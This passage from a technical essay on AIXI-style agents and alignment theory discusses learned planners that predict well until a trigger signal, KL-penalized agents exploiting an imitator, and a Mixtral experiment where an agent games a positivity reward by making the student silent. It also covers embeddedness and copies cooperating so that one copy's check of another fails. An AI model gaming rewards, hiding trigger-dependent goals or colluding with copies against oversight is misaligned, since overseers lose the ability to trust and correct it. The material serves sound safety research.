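Limited search excludes simulated universes. MC-AIXI-CTW's trees contain only counts, and no network that fits in a data centre can simulate physics until a civilisation emerges. But a program could contain a planner directly, without simulating a universe around it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised this worry about trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A planner that predicts well until some signal appears may be short and fast, so a speed penalty would do little to exclude it. The reason to expect such programs to dominate doesn't carry over, because Christiano's comparison of lengths applies to beings who can search through possible worlds with almost unlimited computation. Whether ordinary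 training favours planners with aims of their own is a separate question.

### Staying close to an imitator

A common way to make a language model more useful is to train it first to predict human text and then to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictor (the base policy). The penalty is the KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley derive the policy that does best under this rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022):

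$$\pi^{*}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)} .$$

Here π₀(x) is the base policy's probability of the output x, r(x) is the reward relative to the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A rare output can become typical, though an output with a base probability of zero stays impossible. For example, if one output has a base probability of one in a million and r = 20, and all others have r = 0, that output's new probability is 99.8 per cent.

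Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study the case where the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. Imitation learning trains the imitator to predict well what the person does, but not to rule out what the person would never do. Suppose the person never presses a red button and the imitator presses it with probability 1/1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

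Their main theorem measures how cheaply an agent can exploit this. The imitator ξ is a Solomonoff mixture over programs that predict actions and observations together. Let R be the function the agent maximises, and let E be an event that happens now, after the history h, for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable one, some policy π achieves more than v with a divergence, in bits, of at most

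$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;K(R)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d ,$$

where d is a constant. The bound covers the agent's whole remaining life, not a single action.

To prove it, Cohen and colleagues take each program in the mixture and add an instruction to choose actions, once E has happened, by searching for a policy worth more than v. The added instruction takes no more bits than the right-hand side, so each modified program has at least a corresponding fraction of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can distinguish them. If the added instruction takes 60 bits, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰ to the person starting to maximise R, and the agent can act on that possibility for a total penalty of 60 bits.

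The search needs the third term to recognise a good enough policy. This term can grow with the history, but slowly. An agent that accepts half of the best value can make v·ξ(h) a power of two, and an exponent of about a million takes at most about 30 bits to describe.

More training data hardly helps, because simple new events never run out. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this, they compare the simplest unprecedented event in your second month of life with the simplest one in the past month.

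The proof requires an imitator that gives every program some probability, and an agent that can find the rewarding policy. No network meets the first condition exactly, so Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker version with Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. One copy of Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. Another network rated how positive the student's replies were, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation had 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's architecture limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

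With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. The agent also changed the line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget at the start, because Mixtral predicts more silences once a transcript contains a few. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. In longer conversations, silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the agent's in 89 per cent of pairs at 20 nats and 85 per cent at 10.

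A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a base probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from the imitator. This is a guess about data they could not inspect. The experiment covered one task and a handful of training runs, and it left out part of the theory. It doesn't confirm that highly rewarded policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than earning a high reward. It does show that an agent can redirect an ordinary predictor into a simple pattern using a small, one-off part of its budget.

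Deleting the imitator's rarest choices would not necessarily prevent this. Choosing a token with a base probability of 5 per cent adds about 3 nats to the KL divergence, so a limit of 20 nats allows six such choices, and a filter that removed tokens below 1 per cent would remove none of them. Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability, instead of KL divergence is worse. Under that limit, only the actions that are best for the agent's flawed reward become more likely, even if the base policy is the trusted person's own.

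Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently credible hypothesis and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the credible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person being imitated. No one has yet found a practical way to build it. An ensemble of networks might work, but if every network gives the same bad action a positive probability, the imitator does too. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs later dropped the penalty for moving away from an imitator.

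### Why failures transfer more easily

Of these five failures, the ones driven by reward are the most likely to carry over to approximations. A planner with a fair tolerance for error still obeys a dogmatic prior or tests its camera, because it would lose more reward by doing otherwise than the tolerance allows. Safety guarantees often lack such a margin in reward, since small risks reduce reward very little.

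Guarantees and failures also place different demands on an approximation. A guarantee that something never happens requires the approximation to be right wherever an error could lead to that outcome. A failure needs only one such error, and a planner searches for it. If an imitator leaves too much probability on a thousand bad behaviours and further training corrects 990 of them, the agent can still choose the most rewarding of the remaining ten.

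This claim is about the mechanisms behind the failures, not the theorems. The proof that curiosity kills does not apply to any program, and simulating civilisations needs more computation than any machine will have. A simpler version of each danger remains, such as a door with two possible rooms behind it in the first case or a network that contains a planner in the second, but each needs a separate argument.

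Programs that avoid a failure because they are too weak to commit it will lose this protection as they improve. Even if MC-AIXI-CTW behaved well for a long time, its designers could infer nothing from this about a successor that can distinguish the camera from the box.

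## Is a theorem about an agent that nobody can build worth having?

Veness and colleagues, who built MC-AIXI-CTW, thought a theorem about an agent that nobody can build was worth having. They gave AIXI the same role as two older ideals: minimax, which picks the option with the best worst case, and empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the fewest errors on the data at hand. Both often take too much computation to carry out exactly, but they have guided the design of practical methods.

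Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended a stronger view, that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power don't yet understand it. Yudkowsky calls studying a problem as if computing power were unlimited "unbounded analysis". Soares illustrated the idea with chess in his 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, by searching every line of play to its end. The remaining problem was efficiency, since there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

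The method can also separate problems that more hardware would solve from those it would not. A reward maximiser with unlimited computing power still has a motive to hold a card in front of its camera, so researchers can study that motive before anyone knows how to build a capable planner.

Unlike AIXI, perfect chess is a finite calculation that a fast enough machine would finish. No program computes AIXI, so the "unlimited computing power" needed to run it has to include answers to questions that no program can answer.

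### Approximating AIXI from below

Leike writes in the abstract of his thesis that AIXI can't be approximated with finite computation, although almost-optimal versions are limit computable. *From AGI to ASI*, co-written by AIXI's inventor, claims that algorithms can approximate AIXI "from below" and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. The two statements concern different things, since Leike means the exact policy. A policy is not a number, so it can't be approximated from below. AIXI's value after a given history is a number, but it is a quotient, so estimates of it may rise and fall.

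The claim in *From AGI to ASI* makes most sense for the score from the start of the agent's life, when there is no history whose probability the score must be divided by. A program can list all finite plans and run the hypotheses in the mixture for longer and longer. For each plan, it adds up the expected reward found so far, and its current answer is the plan with the highest total. These totals never fall, and the highest total converges to AIXI's score.

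The guarantee of improvement applies to that total, not to the chosen plan's true score. Suppose plan A has a total of 0.3 and a true score of 0.8. If plan B's total then reaches 0.31, the program switches to B. If B's true score is also 0.31, more computation has made the agent worse. In the long run, the chosen plan's true score must approach the best one, because it can't be lower than the plan's total. But for at least some universal machines, no program can compute how long this takes.

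*From AGI to ASI* concedes that brute-force versions of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily, and that AIXI's theory has not been the main influence on modern AI. Its more practical argument is that AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner. A large network trained to predict many kinds of data is a rough substitute for the predictor, and software that searches and plans could serve as the planner. The paper finds no fundamental theoretical obstacle to developing this approach much further, but says its arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

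It also compares AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't include instructions for building a combustion engine. The comparison is too generous in one way, because thermodynamics limits the efficiency of every engine, while AIXI's score limits only an average over all computable environments. The paper acknowledges that a specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but adds that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as the other system.

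### When unlimited computation misleads

One objection to unbounded analysis is that a solution that needs unlimited computation may have no efficient counterpart. The idea of searching every line of play led to practical chess programs only because people found good ways to evaluate a position without searching to the end. Some parts of an ideal agent may have no such shortcut. A safety proof may also depend on the part that a shortcut replaces, as when a neural network replaces the exact mixture.

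Limits on computation can also make a problem solvable. Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power needs a secret key as long as the message. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. It works only because attackers can't do enough computation, so someone who studied only unlimited attackers would have concluded that it was impossible.

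Unlimited computation can also create dangers that real systems don't face, such as the simulated civilisations Paul Christiano described in the universal prior. Christiano has argued for working on "prosaic AI alignment", which assumes that people will build advanced AI with roughly the machine-learning methods they already have.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018) keeps the mathematical approach but looks for agents that efficient algorithms can implement, with bounds on their regret, which is the reward they lose compared with the best policy. A regret bound covers a finite period, so an agent that starts to behave well only after a trillion years can't satisfy it.

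Finite-time performance guarantees are impossible in general if the environment may contain traps. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy proves one by letting the agent occasionally hand an action over to an advisor. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, whereas AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, so the guarantee requires giving up most of AIXI's generality.

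Computability and finite-time bounds are separate requirements. The agent in Golden Handcuffs has a finite-time bound but is not computable, and the bound can take far too long to become informative. The context-tree mixture in MC-AIXI-CTW meets both requirements for prediction, but only in environments that its trees can describe. A bound also has to be small enough to matter for the task, which is a stricter test than computability.

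### An agent outside its world

A further objection is that approximating AIXI changes what kind of thing the agent is. AIXI is incomputable, so it can't be part of any world that its own hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to rewrite his mind. A computer that runs an approximation of AIXI, however, is part of the world it acts in, so people can copy it, inspect its code or damage it.

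Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Soares argued in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) that an agent with AIXI's design goes wrong on a physical machine because its calculations, as well as its actions, can affect the world.

AIXI can represent some kinds of damage. Its hypotheses include worlds where all rewards stop after the anvil falls, or where the agent's commands no longer have any effect. But it can't represent a change in how well it will choose. Suppose a robot can decline a job and get a reward of 0.8, or accept it and then face two options with rewards of 1 and 0. The job puts the robot's computer into a low-power mode, in which it chooses at random. The expected reward from accepting is therefore 0.5, but a planner like AIXI values the job at 1, because its rule takes the maximum at each later step, as if it were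 certain to choose the best action.

Experience will not correct this mistake. After a hundred jobs, the robot has seen that the right option gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, as its model predicted. The model never predicted which option the robot would take, so it made no error the robot could learn from. Only a machine that imitates AIXI can make this mistake, because AIXI itself has no computer to slow down.

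### Treating actions as evidence

The obvious repair is to predict actions in the same way as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts both.

An action then becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally credible. In the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 either way. In the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and never gets a reward. AIXI would expect 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it does not, because pressing makes the first hypothesis more credible. So it presses, although pressing has no effect on the reward. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that is the best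 evidence of a good outcome. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action causes.

Joint AIXI's model can fail to learn a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some sequence of actions, the probability that the model assigns to all the correct rewards up to a given step goes to zero as the steps increase. These actions follow no computable rule, and fitting them interferes with the model's predictions of the rewards. Under AIXI's own mixture, the probability of the correct rewards never drops below the weight that the mixture gives this environment.

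Replacing Solomonoff's prior with its normalised version, M_norm, removes the failure. The probability of the correct next percept then converges to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever take the actions that cause the failure, since in the theorem an adversary can choose them.

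No one has shown that Joint AIXI is easier to compute than AIXI. The conditional probabilities it uses are limit computable, with or without normalisation. The same reasoning as for AIXI then shows that some limit-computable policy is within ε of the best, and that the exact policy is at Δ⁰₃ or lower.

### Agents that can model one another

The same difficulty appears when one agent has to predict another of its own kind. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known, endlessly repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. But a player that does best against a whole class of strategies usually has to be cleverer than all of them,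 so its own strategy falls outside the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example uses the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so the class has the required property. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, removes that property.

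Leike and colleagues find a far larger class by using a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device on which the proof for AIQI also relies. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine T output 1 on input x with a probability above p?", where T may consult the same oracle. Its answers can be random, which prevents a contradiction when a machine asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle gives each answer with probability 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer in that case.

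This freedom also removes two difficulties that AIXI has. The first is that a machine might never output anything. The oracle assigns the missing probability to some output, so the agent doesn't have to interpret that probability as the chance of death. The second is that two actions might have exactly the same value. To choose between actions α and β, the agent asks the oracle whether a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2 does so more than half the time. If V(α) is 0.7 and V(β) is 0.6, the probability is 0.55, and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.

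The mixture over all machines with this oracle is itself a machine with this oracle, and so is an optimal policy for that mixture. An agent's hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain other agents exactly like it.

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. At stage k, their algorithm has a provisional oracle that answers each of the first k questions with a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). The algorithm checks this oracle by running the machines in those questions for k steps. It then looks for a finer version that also covers question k + 1, and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has only finitely many versions to try, so every choice eventually becomes permanent.

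An exactly optimal policy for this class is therefore limit computable, if the policy may randomise. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than anything proved for exact AIXI. They regard the oracle as an underrated way to model AIXI as part of its own environment. They think its serious limitation is that it still describes agents with unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

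As is usual with limit procedures, no program can tell when the oracle's answers have become accurate. The construction also relies on every agent using the same oracle. Two machines that stop the algorithm at different stages may be using different provisional oracles, and nothing guarantees that their beliefs about each other are consistent.

### What such agents learn to play

Leike and colleagues show that if the agents know a computable game and one another's policies, there are limit-computable policies that form a Nash equilibrium, even after unexpected moves. Agents that don't know the game may never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 2 wins a third of the time but could win every time by repeating tails, tails,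 heads. Dogmatic priors can keep both players in this pattern even though each prior includes the truth.

Thompson sampling solves this problem because its random choice of hypotheses makes the agents explore. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, the probability that such an agent's policy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. These policies are also limit computable.

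An equilibrium of this kind may still be a bad outcome, since any policy is a best response for an agent caught in a trap. The agents also need not respond well in situations they never reach.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by two of the same researchers with Wyeth and Hutter, corrects and extends these results. According to the newer paper, the 2016 work focused on unknown games and did not state or prove a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It provides one, and allows the oracle any finite number of possible outputs instead of only two.

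It also applies the oracle to Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. The original theory of Self-AIXI assumed that the policies the agent considered possible included an optimal one, but it didn't specify a class of policies for which this was true. The oracle provides such a class, and the resulting agent is limit computable. An agent of this general type could learn the true value of the low-power job if its hypotheses about its own behaviour include choosing at random.

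### Cooperating with a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by dropping the assumption that agent and environment are independent. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include their own behaviour, so an agent can learn about others that resemble it by observing itself.

A prior that favors short programs makes such resemblance likely before any observations. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies of the same agent takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the description twice. The paper proves that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

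This changes what the agents do in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Suppose each player gets a reward of 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect, since defecting gives a higher reward against either choice. But if the copy makes the same choice with probability s, the expected reward is 0.6s for cooperating and 1 − 0.8s for defecting, so cooperation is better once s exceeds about 0.71.

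The paper proves that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy is within ε of the best according to the agent's own beliefs. To satisfy the condition for a class that includes all computable universes, it again uses reflective oracles. No program can compute beliefs this broad. They would be limit computable if the construction needed only a limit-computable oracle and ordinary computation using that oracle.

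Cooperation between copies of a system is sometimes undesirable for safety. For example, a designer might have one copy check another's work. A proof that treats the two copies as independent would not apply if each takes its own willingness to overlook errors as evidence that the other will do the same.

### A world bigger than the agent

All of these agents are embedded in the sense that their hypotheses can include the agents themselves, but none has limited memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead describe an agent that is a finite machine and, however large it is, sits inside a larger world. That world can simulate any computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

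Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its own experience. They prove that an agent's size limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning does worse than one that continues. The theory of AIXI, by contrast, is mostly about whether an agent's predictions and values eventually converge. This contrast depends partly on the goal, since interactivity favours continued change and is different from collecting reward. The agents in their experiments were ordinary computable programs. Deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as their size increased.

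They also identify a case where the old separation between agent and environment holds even for a machine that is part of its world. If the rest of the world can affect the machine's internal state only through its designated inputs, the machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. A computer meets this condition only as long as nothing else can change its memory. Overheating, a faulty chip or an operator who edits the files directly could each violate it.
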